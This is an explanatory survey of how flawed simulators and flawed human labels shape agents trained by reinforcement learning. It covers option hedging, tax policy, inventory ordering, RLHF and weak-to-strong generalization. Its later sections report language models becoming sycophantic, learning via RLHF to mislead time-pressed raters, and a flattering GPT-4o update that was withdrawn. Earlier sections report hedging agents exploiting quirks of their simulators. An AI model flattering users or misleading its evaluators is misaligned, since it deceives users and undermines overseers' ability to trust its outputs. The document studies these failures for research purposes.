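An economic simulator relies on assumptions about how everything around the agent will respond, including prices, customers, suppliers and taxpayers. The agent tries an action, the simulator calculates what happens next, and the developers compute a reward from the result. The simulator is the formal model here, and its errors affect the rewards the agent is trained on.

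Simulators are attractive for training agents because they can supply large amounts of data. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) points out that reinforcement learning researchers can generate millions of simulated histories with very few resources, while economists mostly work with records of what people did. But extra histories don't reduce the error in the simulator's model, and Rawat concludes that the successes of reinforcement learning still depend on accurate simulators.

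### Hedging an option on simulated prices

Finance is a good place to measure the damage from a wrong simulator, because researchers can replay recorded prices and calculate what an agent would have earned.

A call option pays its buyer the amount by which a stock ends above an agreed price. A bank that sells one can offset, or hedge, the risk by holding some of the stock and adjusting the holding as the price moves. The standard Black-Scholes formula gives the right holding if trading is free and continuous and if volatility, the size of the stock's typical price swings, never changes. Buehler and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, proposed training a neural network instead. They simulate many price paths, let the network choose a holding on each date, and calculate the bank's profit on each path as

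premium received + the sum of (holding × next price change) − option payoff − trading costs.

They then adjust the network to reduce a measure of risk across all the paths. One common measure, called the tail loss below, is the average of the worst 5% of losses.

Buehler and colleagues call their algorithms "entirely model-free", meaning that they work with any market model. The developer must still choose a model to generate the price paths, and the network learns the holdings that suit that model. Suppose a bank sells a call with a $100 strike for $5 on a stock priced at $100, and the simulator moves the stock to either $110 or $90. The bank breaks even both ways if it holds half a share, since 5 + 5 − 10 = 0 and 5 − 5 − 0 = 0. But if the real stock rises to $120 instead of $110, the bank loses $5. To break even at both $120 and $90, it needed to hold two-thirds of a share and charge a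 premium of $6.67.

### How much a wrong market model costs

In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) trained a hedging network on paths from the Heston model, in which volatility varies at random but tends to return to a normal level. They looked for the small shifts in the test prices that would most increase the network's loss. Shifts of about 0.1 raised the loss from 1.93 to 2.45, and shifts of about 0.5 raised it to 8.07. The smaller shifts barely changed the covariances between prices on different dates, so someone checking the simulator against market statistics could easily miss an error of this kind.

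These are worst cases, and real price movements aren't designed to exploit a bank's weaknesses. When He and colleagues instead changed the Heston parameters at random by up to 10%, the results stayed close to those on paths from the original model. The network was therefore fragile to errors chosen to harm its performance, but not to moderate errors in general.

*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market over eight consecutive periods, in which long-run volatility rises from 20% to 40% a year and the stock's average return rises from zero to 20%. A hedging network trained on the first five periods had a tail loss of 6.87 in the sixth, 7.95 in the seventh and 8.99 in the eighth. Part of this increase would affect any hedger, because covering an option costs more when prices swing more widely. But a more robust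 network trained on the same five periods had a tail loss of 7.27 in the eighth, so at least 1.72 of the first network's loss in that period was avoidable.

Schneider and colleagues trained the robust network by repeatedly giving extra weight to the paths on which it lost most and shifting prices in whatever direction increased its losses. This protection slightly lowered its average profit, from −4.53 to −4.57.

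A less realistic market model can be the better one to train on. *Adversarial Deep Hedging* (2023) compared networks trained on paths from the more realistic Heston model with networks trained on simpler paths of constant volatility. Heston training tended to do better when the goal was to limit tail losses, but not under entropic risk, which penalises every loss and penalises large losses far more heavily. There, the simpler paths tended to work better.

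### Training across many markets

Developers who doubt their market model can train an agent on a range of models. Lütkebohmert, Schmidt and Sester (2021), in *Robust deep hedging*, repeatedly estimated a price model's parameters on data from 2008 to early 2020 and used the highest and lowest estimates as limits. During training, they drew new parameters between these limits at every time step. They then tested the network on the real prices of 20 large American companies, using an option that pays out if a stock's average price over 30 trading days is below its starting price. The table shows the average hedging error as a multiple of the price of each hedge.

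| Trained on | March–April 2020 | Three calmer periods |
|---|---|---|
| One model, fitted to the latest 250 days | 5.89 | 0.44 |
| A range of models | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Constant volatility, latest 250 days | 5.79 | 0.46 |

Training on the latest data worked very badly in the pandemic crash, because the year before had been much calmer. In the calmer periods, training on the wide range raised the average error by about a quarter, and its worst single error was 2.92, compared with 0.96 for the fixed model. If these figures were typical, training on the wide range would give the lower average error overall as long as at least one period in 45 resembled the crash.

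That calculation depends heavily on one crash, in which the 20 stocks moved largely together. The measure probably also makes the robust network look better than it is, because it divides the error by the price of the hedge, and a network trained on more volatile paths usually sets a higher price.

Lütkebohmert and colleagues also fixed one parameter at a time while varying the rest. Fixing either parameter for the stock's average direction hardly changed the error during the crash, but fixing one of the volatility parameters raised it to 5.14. A developer with limited time should therefore start with volatility.

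He and colleagues tested their own robust method on five of the same companies from the same starting date. With prices scaled to start at 10, agents trained in the ordinary way on one model lost 2.19 on average. Agents trained on a range of models lost 0.43, those trained against harmful price shifts lost 0.40, and those trained with both methods lost 0.37. The test used one price path per company, so the differences among these last three results mean little, but all three losses were far smaller than the loss from ordinary training.

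Robust training does not always worsen results when the original model was right. In Schneider and colleagues' test with an unchanging market, it lowered the tail loss by 2.4% and left average profit the same. With trading costs included, the reduction in tail loss was only 0.3%. These results probably differ from the 2021 study's because Schneider and colleagues used separate validation data to choose how much protection to add, and so could add almost none, while Lütkebohmert and colleagues fixed the range in advance. But validation data can only reveal changes that have already begun. In the test with a changing market, the validation period came after the training periods, and the market had already moved toward the test conditions.

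Results from He and colleagues also show that robust training can help for a reason other than protecting against a wrong model. With only 5,000 training paths, it cut the average loss from 6.21 to 2.86 on new paths from the same model. With 100,000 paths, networks trained with and without it both had an average loss of about 1.95, so the gain with little data came from reducing learning error.

### From simulated to recorded option prices

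*Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (2026), a study of Bitcoin options, warns that many comparisons test the network on simulated paths and against rules that ignore trading costs, and that both practices tend to favour the network. Even the "market-data" experiments by Schneider and colleagues test on paths simulated from models fitted to later prices.

In *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026) used recorded option prices. Their agent has sold a call on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and can trade both the index and a second call that expires later. They fitted the Heston model separately to each of 251 trading days in 2018, trained the agent on 360,000 simulated episodes, and tested it on 1,193 real ones from 2019 to 2022. The table gives the standard deviation of profit, as a percentage of the index's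 starting level, for the agent and for two rules that traders use. A lower standard deviation means a better hedge.

| | Trained agent | Traders' rule, index and option | Traders' rule, index only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated prices | 0.48 | 0.58 | 1.29 |
| Real prices, 2019–2022 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 1.17 |
| 2019 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2020 | 0.72 | 1.03 | 2.18 |
| 2021 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 2022 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

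Overall, the agent did as well on real prices as on simulated ones, but its lead over the traders' two-instrument rule comes mostly from 2020. The rule did better than the agent in 2021 and 2022, and hedging with the index alone did best in 2022. The episodes come from only 15 separate stretches of 60 trading days, too few to settle which method is better in a normal year.

The agent's holdings are more informative than its profits because they show that it learned to act on an assumption of the simulator. In the Heston model, a jump in volatility soon fades, so it affects an option that expires soon more than one that expires later. Offsetting the jump therefore takes more of the later option than the traders' rule recommends. The agent held 0.76 units of the later option on simulated prices and 0.77 on real prices, while the rule gave 0.70 on both. Holding more than the rule recommended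 helped when volatility jumped in 2020, but the agent still did so in the calm of 2021. Colombi and colleagues conclude that such an agent will probably share the weaknesses of the model it was trained on.

Training on real prices avoids the Heston model's assumptions but assumes that the future will resemble the training years. Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, trained agents on past S&P 500 options and tested each on a later year. The agents owned a call and bet against the index to offset it. They usually bet less than the Black-Scholes amount, because volatility tends to rise when the index falls, which limits the drop in the call's price. Compared with Black-Scholes hedging, this significantly reduced the spread of bad outcomes in seven of nine years.

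It failed in 2022, when the index fell by about 20% and volatility did little to hold up call prices. On days when the index and the call both fell, the agent's bet recovered 92% of the average loss on the call, while the Black-Scholes bet recovered 101%. The agent had learned a real pattern from its training years, but it weakened, much as the hotel's pricing model failed when rivals changed their behaviour.

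Colombi and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Mikkilä and Kanniainen in which an agent trained on intraday S&P 500 prices beat one trained in a simulator. Colombi's team still prefers simulators, because real data are scarce and a developer can check an agent in a simulated market where the right answer is known. Training in a simulator and keeping recent real prices for validation would use the strengths of both.

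### Profits that exist only in the simulator

A hedging agent can also exploit its simulator. If simulated stocks rise by 1% a month on average, an agent rewarded partly for profit will hold more stock than the hedge requires. If real stocks don't rise on average, the extra stock adds risk without expected profit. *Is the difference between deep hedging and delta hedging a statistical arbitrage?* (2024) found that, in simulated markets, the network added speculative trades to an ordinary hedge when the risk measure penalised losses too lightly relative to its reward for gains. A suitable risk measure prevented this but made the strategy less profitable.

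Colombi and colleagues prevented this by changing the simulated market instead of the agent's goal. They trained the agent on prices from which no strategy can profit on average, so it could only improve its score by reducing risk and costs. This assumption is false, since real markets do reward some risks, but it is sensible to make it deliberately.

### Taxes for simulated workers

One bank's hedging barely moves option prices, but taxes change how people behave. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy can stop holding under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

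Suppose workers earn $100 each when the tax rate is 20%. A simulator that keeps earnings fixed predicts revenue of $60 per worker at a rate of 60%, and an agent rewarded for revenue will raise the rate to 100%. If earnings are really $125 × (1 − the tax rate), a 60% rate raises $30 per worker and a 100% rate raises nothing. The best rate is 50%, which raises $31.25.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng et al., 2020) addressed the critique by letting the simulated workers learn too. The workers gather materials, trade them and build houses, and each tries to maximize its utility from income minus the effort of working. A government agent sets the tax rates and learns from the results while the workers adapt to it. In simulation, its taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the alternatives, which included a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It taxed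 top incomes more heavily and gave larger subsidies to low earners.

A second paper, also called *The AI Economist* (2021), reports that in very simple economies, the method finds the tax that is best according to economic theory. This is good evidence that the training works, but not that the simulated workers resemble people. The workers did learn to game the taxes, as real taxpayers do, and the learned tax policy still performed well.

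Retraining the workers answers the Lucas critique only for responses that the simulator allows, because the workers' utility function and possible actions stay fixed. Suppose that, in the example above, people also hide a third of their income whenever the rate exceeds 40%. A 50% rate then raises only $20.83, and the best rate is 40%, which raises $30. Training the simulated workers for longer would not reveal this, because they have no way to hide income.

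Zheng and colleagues also tested the taxes on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The learned tax balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula, so its advantage in simulation did not carry over. It did better than the formula on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes, which is a respectable result for a policy trained only on simulated workers. But the participants were playing a short game for small sums, so the trial couldn't capture slower responses to a tax, such as changing careers or moving abroad.

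The team applied the framework to pandemic policy in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021). They call the work a proof of concept and do not endorse its policies for actual use.

### Inventory agents in live operation

Ordering stock for a shop is an easier problem, because customers rarely know or care how much the shop ordered. If 80 people wanted an item last week, a developer can score any order size against that demand. An order of 50 would have left 30 customers without the item, and an order of 100 would have left 20 items unsold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) identifies this ability to replay history under a different policy as one of two properties its training method relies on.

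The replay still contains assumptions. If 80 customers each wanted an item last week but the shop had only 50, its records show just 50 sales, so someone has to estimate the missing demand. Suppliers can also respond to the shop's orders by delivering late or sending less.

*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues at Amazon, 2022) turns historical data into a simulator with uncertain delivery times, lost sales and related demand for different products. It reports that the trained agent outperformed simpler ordering rules both in simulation and in real use. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, also at Amazon, 2025) trains agents using only information that a retailer would have had at the time, without assuming a known distribution of demand. It also builds mathematically derived features of the best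 policy into the network, so theory constrains the agent without supplying all of its data.

*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports the most detailed live results. It describes three trials at "a large e-retailer", lasting several months and covering thousands of products. In each trial, a trained agent ordered some products and the company's existing rule ordered others. The agent in the first trial had learned in a simulator where each order arrives all at once after a delay, and the agent in the other two had learned in one where an order can arrive in several parts.

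| | Reward | Stock held | Quantity ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1, whole orders | No clear change | −15.2% | +31.1% |
| Trial 2, partial deliveries | +3.5% | +11.1% | −7.2% |
| Trial 3, partial deliveries | +2.7% | +3.3% | No clear change |

In the first trial, the agent ordered far more than the existing rule but ended up with less stock, possibly because suppliers often delivered less than it ordered, which its simulator did not allow for. The later agents raised the reward, which fits the idea that a better model of deliveries helped. But the trials took place separately, so other differences between them may also have contributed.

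The researchers checked the newer simulator by using it to predict how the first agent would change stock levels. The change measured in the live trial fell within the prediction's confidence interval. This is a much stronger test than showing that simulated demand looks realistic, because it compares the simulator with the real effect of changing the policy. But it covers one agent and one outcome, stock levels, and the researchers claim accuracy only for that outcome. A simulator that correctly predicts one agent's effect can still mislead the next agent trained in it, as Ariq and Ahmad found when they optimised policies further against a fixed model.

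Randomised trials of this kind are the best available evidence that an agent trained in a simulator can improve a real business. Outsiders can't judge how large the benefit is, because the published results are percentage changes relative to a rule that only the retailer can inspect. A 3.5% gain over a poorly tuned rule would be much less impressive than the same gain over a good one. The public evidence for hedging is weaker. He et al. write that the industry has widely adopted deep hedging, but all the hedging results above come from simulated or replayed prices, and none from the accounts of a bank that used it.

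## How errors in human labels compare

The usual alternative to a solver or a simulator is to ask people which action is best. People make mistakes too, but human labels differ from computed ones in how random their errors are, how often many labels share the same error, how well they cover unusual cases, how easy their errors are to find, and whose values they express.

### When more labellers help

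Suppose five people label each case, each errs independently 20% of the time, and the developer uses the majority's answer. The majority is wrong if at least three of them err, which has a probability of

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%.

With 21 labellers, the panel's error rate falls to 0.1%. Suppose a formal model is wrong in every case of one type, which covers 5% of situations, and right in all others. Its error rate is slightly lower than that of the panel of five, but computing a wrong label again gives the same wrong answer.

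An agent trained on the formal model's labels can learn the model's errors along with its correct answers, because the errors follow a pattern. The panel's errors have no pattern, so the best fit to its labels is the right answer in every type of case. Given enough cases, that would be true even with one labeller per case, because 80% of the labels would still be right.

Errors in human labels cancel out only if they are independent. Suppose a wrong answer sometimes sounds so convincing that 70% of people choose it. The table compares how often the majority would be wrong in those cases with how often it would be wrong when errors are independent.

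| Labellers per case | Independent 20% errors | Convincing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 84% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 97% |

When a wrong answer is convincing enough to fool most labellers, adding more labellers makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. A panel of 21 is then wrong nearly as often as a formal model that always gets this type of case wrong, and it costs far more.

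### Flattery and persuasion

Such shared errors are common enough to affect real training. Most chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they fit a reward model to people's comparisons between answers, then train the language model to score highly on it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected for this purpose, and found that matching the user's existing beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

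The same paper also tested the reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2. The model scored a well-written confirmation of a user's misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Adding an explanation to the correction helped, but for the hardest misconceptions the model still scored the confirmation higher almost half the time. People usually preferred the correction with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

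Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a language model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After RLHF, people accepted the model's answers more often, although the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. More time might have reduced these errors, but commercial raters usually work under time pressure too.

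Tone can mislead raters even without such training. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that people noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers. Labellers may also prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A reward model can then apply such a preference where it makes no sense. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if most of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, the reward model may reward detail and politeness everywhere.

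In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. Millions of ratings did not solve the problem, because many of the raters liked the flattery.

Reinforcement learning can make these errors worse because the language model learns to give more of the answers that people wrongly approve. The same can happen with an incomplete formula.

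### Unusual cases, hidden errors and values

People can respond to facts that nobody thought to put in a formula. A person who sees that a traveller uses a wheelchair will probably reject a flight with a 30-minute connection, even if the instructions mention only price and duration.

People can label only a limited number of cases, so they see few rare ones. If a type of case makes up 1% of situations and the budget covers 200 cases, the labellers will see about two of that type. A solver can label 10,000 such cases as easily as two. Computed labels therefore cover rare combinations of known variables better, although human labels can reflect variables that the designers missed.

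People can also check a solver's labels. If the solver is wrong in 5% of situations, a random sample of 59 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Suppose five people, who each err independently 20% of the time, check 100 cases and decide each by majority vote. On average, they will correctly contradict the solver about 4.7 times and wrongly contradict it about 5.5 times. The solver's errors will all be of one type, while the panel's will have no pattern, so a developer who reads the ten or so disagreements could plausibly tell them apart.

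Human checkers can notice what a formal model leaves out only in real cases, because cases that a program generates from the model contain nothing the model leaves out. Shared human errors are also hard to find from the labels alone. Disagreement between raters reveals random error, but raters who all like flattery will agree with one another. Wen and colleagues had to know the right answers already to measure how often people accepted wrong ones.

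The last difference is whose values the labels express. A formula expresses the values of whoever wrote it, and other people can at least read it. Human labels reflect the values of the people a company hires and the instructions it gives them. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably came from carelessness and some from different views of what makes a good answer. A majority vote corrects carelessness, but it settles differences of opinion in favor of the larger group.

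### The formal model inside human feedback

Training on human comparisons usually requires a formal model as well, because the developer has to turn choices into rewards. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A gap of 0 means people are evenly split, a gap of 1 means 73% prefer A, and a gap of 3 means 95% do. Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

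Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, extends this to any number of actions. It assumes that a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × value of the action),

where a higher β means that the person picks the best action more reliably. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Both models use a person's mistakes to estimate how much they care. If 80% of people choose A, the Bradley-Terry gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. But if the other 20% were tired and would have made as many mistakes on any pair, the fit gives every pair the same gap, whether the better answer fixes a comma or corrects a dangerous dose of medicine. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes this objection and adds that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so nobody can observe the percentages directly. In its experiments, the Bradley-Terry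 assumption failed, and the inferred gaps poorly predicted how strongly people said they preferred one answer.

Preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can express this, and if each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles arise when different qualities matter in different comparisons.

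The same paper cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't always reveal the mix of preferences behind them. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. If each person compares one pair, every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. But the compromise answer, the one nobody ranks last, is B in the first population and A in the second. Asking people to rank all three answers would distinguish the two populations.

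### If people don't choose as the model assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behaviour, so it needs a model of how people act on their preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the usual models are too simple. Most work in the field assumes, for instance, that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but behavioural research suggests that both assumptions are wrong.

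Some errors in the assumed model are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality and has unlimited data learns a reward with the right optimal policies, whatever the exact probabilities of the person's actions, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. For instance, an algorithm that assumes β = 1 when β is really 2 will double every reward, but its rankings will be right. By contrast, an algorithm that assumes people always act optimally has no such guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

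A tired labeller who errs 20% of the time still meets this condition because they pick the better answer most often, so a sufficiently flexible reward model can recover the right ranking. But if 70% of labellers choose a wrong answer because it is convincing, the condition fails, and the algorithm will learn that the wrong answer is better.

Skalse and Abate also found errors that the noisy-rationality model does not tolerate. If the algorithm assumes the wrong discount rate, or is wrong about what the person's actions lead to, it may learn a reward whose optimal policies differ from those of the true reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even small errors of this kind can have large effects. However small the error in the discount rate, there are cases where the learned reward is nearly unrelated to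 the true one. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected small errors of this kind to have small effects.

Large amounts that nearly cancel can produce this effect. Suppose someone can pay $900 now for $1,000 next year, and also gets a $1 gift now if they accept. They value next year's money at 0.90 of today's, so the offer is worth 900 − 900 + 1 = $1 to them and they tend to accept. An algorithm correctly infers the offer's $1 value from how often they accept, but assumes a factor of 0.91, so it estimates that the later payment is worth only 900/0.91 = $989 to them before discounting. Another program that combines this estimate with the correct factor of 0.90 would value the offer at 890.1 − 900 + 1 = −$8.90 and reject it. Using 0.91 again for the same offer would have given the correct $1, because the two errors cancel.

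Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they start with a negative result. They prove that when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, an assumed model can be extremely close to the person's true behaviour and still lead to a very wrong reward. But the person they construct for the proof behaves strangely at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely in practice.

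Under an extra assumption, they prove that the average squared error in the reward's parameters is at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour,

where c is a constant that depends on how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. Improving the model of the person then lowers the maximum error in proportion. The extra assumption, strong log-concavity, roughly rules out cases where raising the reward for an action makes it less attractive at first and more attractive later. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

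Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed near-perfect play was wrong about where they were trying to land. The error in the inferred location fell steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model closer to the recorded play.

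Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and that it measures the distance between rewards badly. Two rewards with nearly the same values can rank all policies in opposite orders. These are good objections to the theorem, but the experiments show that ordinary human biases can be much less damaging than the worst case. However, each task in the experiments had only one unknown number to infer. Neither set of results transfers directly to chatbots, because a reward model has billions of parameters and no unique best fit, and a comparison between two answers often involves no discounting.

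*Human Irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming noisy rationality made inference much worse. But identifying the right type of bias, such as short-sightedness, was often enough to improve inference considerably, even if the algorithm was wrong about how short-sighted the person was.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

Using several kinds of human feedback can also limit the damage from a wrong model. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) inferred rewards from simulated labellers who gave comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals. The researchers made one kind of feedback violate the algorithm's assumptions, for instance by making the comparisons noisier. The table shows how much of its original performance the trained agent kept in two small navigation tasks.

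| Faulty feedback | Used alone | Combined with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% and 25% | 90% and 90% |
| Ratings | 72% and 51% | 100% and 100% |
| Stop signals | 35% and 22% | 100% and 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% and 10% | 38% and 50% |

The other feedback compensated well for the faulty feedback, except when the demonstrations were faulty. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The faults were also mostly extra noise, and Baur and colleagues leave systematic human bias to future work. Raters who like flattery, for example, might show the same bias in both their comparisons and their ratings.

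Watching the same person in different environments can also help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked across the available environments. If the expert doesn't act as assumed, the theoretical guarantee still holds, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour. This is much more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's results, but it requires known environment dynamics and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

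### When a student corrects its supervisor

So far, the question has been what the labels contain. A capable language model might also recognise that some of them are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by using small models as stand-ins for fallible human supervisors. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. The share of the gap that the student recovered is

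(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Best result with extra methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | From about 0% to above 40% | Better with a chain of intermediate models |
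| Comparisons used to train ChatGPT | About 10% | 30% to 40% |

The students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. The method that reached nearly 80% on language tasks rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. The weakest results came from the ChatGPT comparisons, the closest of these tasks to ordinary human feedback. The 30% to 40% there also depended on stopping training at the best moment, which Burns and colleagues could identify only by looking at the correct labels.

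The students did copy some errors. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so both must sometimes have given the same wrong answer. On the ChatGPT comparisons, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to copy more of the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

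These models are now several generations old. Burns and colleagues also warned that human supervision could work less well than supervision by a small neural network. A language model learns a lot about people from its training text, so it may copy human errors more easily than a small network's errors.

Later theory helps explain when copying happens. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a line of work that bounds the student's error:

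student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε),

where misfit is how far the student's answers are from the labels and ε is a remainder. A student that matches the labels perfectly can't be any better than its supervisor. Disagreeing with the labels doesn't guarantee an improvement either, since ε may be large. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a student might fail to match its supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the main ones as greater capacity, stronger penalties on complicated solutions, and stopping training early.

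The most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact result for simple students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the supervisors' largest error is of a kind the student can represent.

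If language models behave similarly, the errors of formal models are especially easy to copy, because rules like "ignore later rounds" and "ignore the wheelchair" are simple enough for a large model to represent. Random human errors follow no rule, so the student is more likely to filter them out. Favoring flattery is also a simple rule, and a student would probably learn it as easily as a solver's mistake.

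Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled cases alone can't always determine how much weight each supervisor should get. They construct two situations with identical supervisor answers but different best weights. A few verified answers can determine the weights. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, how different their effects on the student are, and how precise the weights must be, but not on the size of the student's representation. This is encouraging for a developer with one solver and one panel of raters, although fine-tuning a language model violates the linearity assumption.

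### Theory first, then human choices

Developers can also train on one source of labels and then the other. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict which gambles people choose. Human data were scarce, so they first trained it on the predictions of BEAST, a psychological theory. BEAST assumes that people combine a gamble's expected value with a few imagined outcomes, some of them biased, for instance towards the worst case. They then trained the network further on real human choices.

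The resulting network predicted human choices better than any earlier method on two standard datasets. The theory supplied unlimited examples of roughly human behaviour, and the human data corrected some of its errors. Bourgin and colleagues also collected more than 240,000 choices on over 13,000 problems. With that much data, a network could learn without the theory, so starting from the theory helped less. This fits the earlier distinction between learning error and model error, since computed labels are most useful when there are too few human labels to learn from.

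Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) found in *Modelling Dataset Bias in Machine-Learned Theories of Economic Decision-Making* that participants in the larger, online dataset often chose nearly at random even when one gamble was clearly better. A network trained on laboratory data and combined with a model of this extra noise predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not been trained on them. So human data can also need a formal model to correct them.

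Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used much more human data in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological theories in almost every experiment. It also did well on some tasks with new stories or altered rules.

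Critics doubt that Centaur reproduces human thinking. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues found that Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's when it generated its own sequence of choices instead of predicting a person's next choice from their previous ones. This matters for training agents because a simulated customer or opponent has to produce whole sequences of choices.

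Even a perfect version of Centaur would predict what people do, including their mistakes. If most people buy an overpriced warranty, it will predict that they do, and an adviser trained on its predictions will recommend the warranty. These predictions would be more useful for describing other people in a formal model. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, they could provide an estimate of how many people return cooperation for each set of payoffs, instead of a fixed assumption of 28%. The Diplomacy agents that stayed close to human play used human data in much the same way.

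### Comparisons at equal cost

No published study appears to compare computed and human labels on the same task at equal cost. Qiu and colleagues came closest by comparing a Bayesian program's guesses with travellers' true choices. But the travellers were simulated, and their choices showed which flight each one wanted, whereas a human labeller would have had to guess. In poker, Maugin and Cazenave's model did better when they added solver labels to a professional's decisions, but this also gave it more training data.

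Baur and colleagues compared different kinds of simulated human feedback, keeping the total number of labels fixed. Combining kinds matched or beat the best single kind in three control tasks. In the small navigation tasks, using only one informative kind was often better. The researchers fixed the number of labels rather than the money spent on them, although a demonstration usually takes a person much longer than a comparison.

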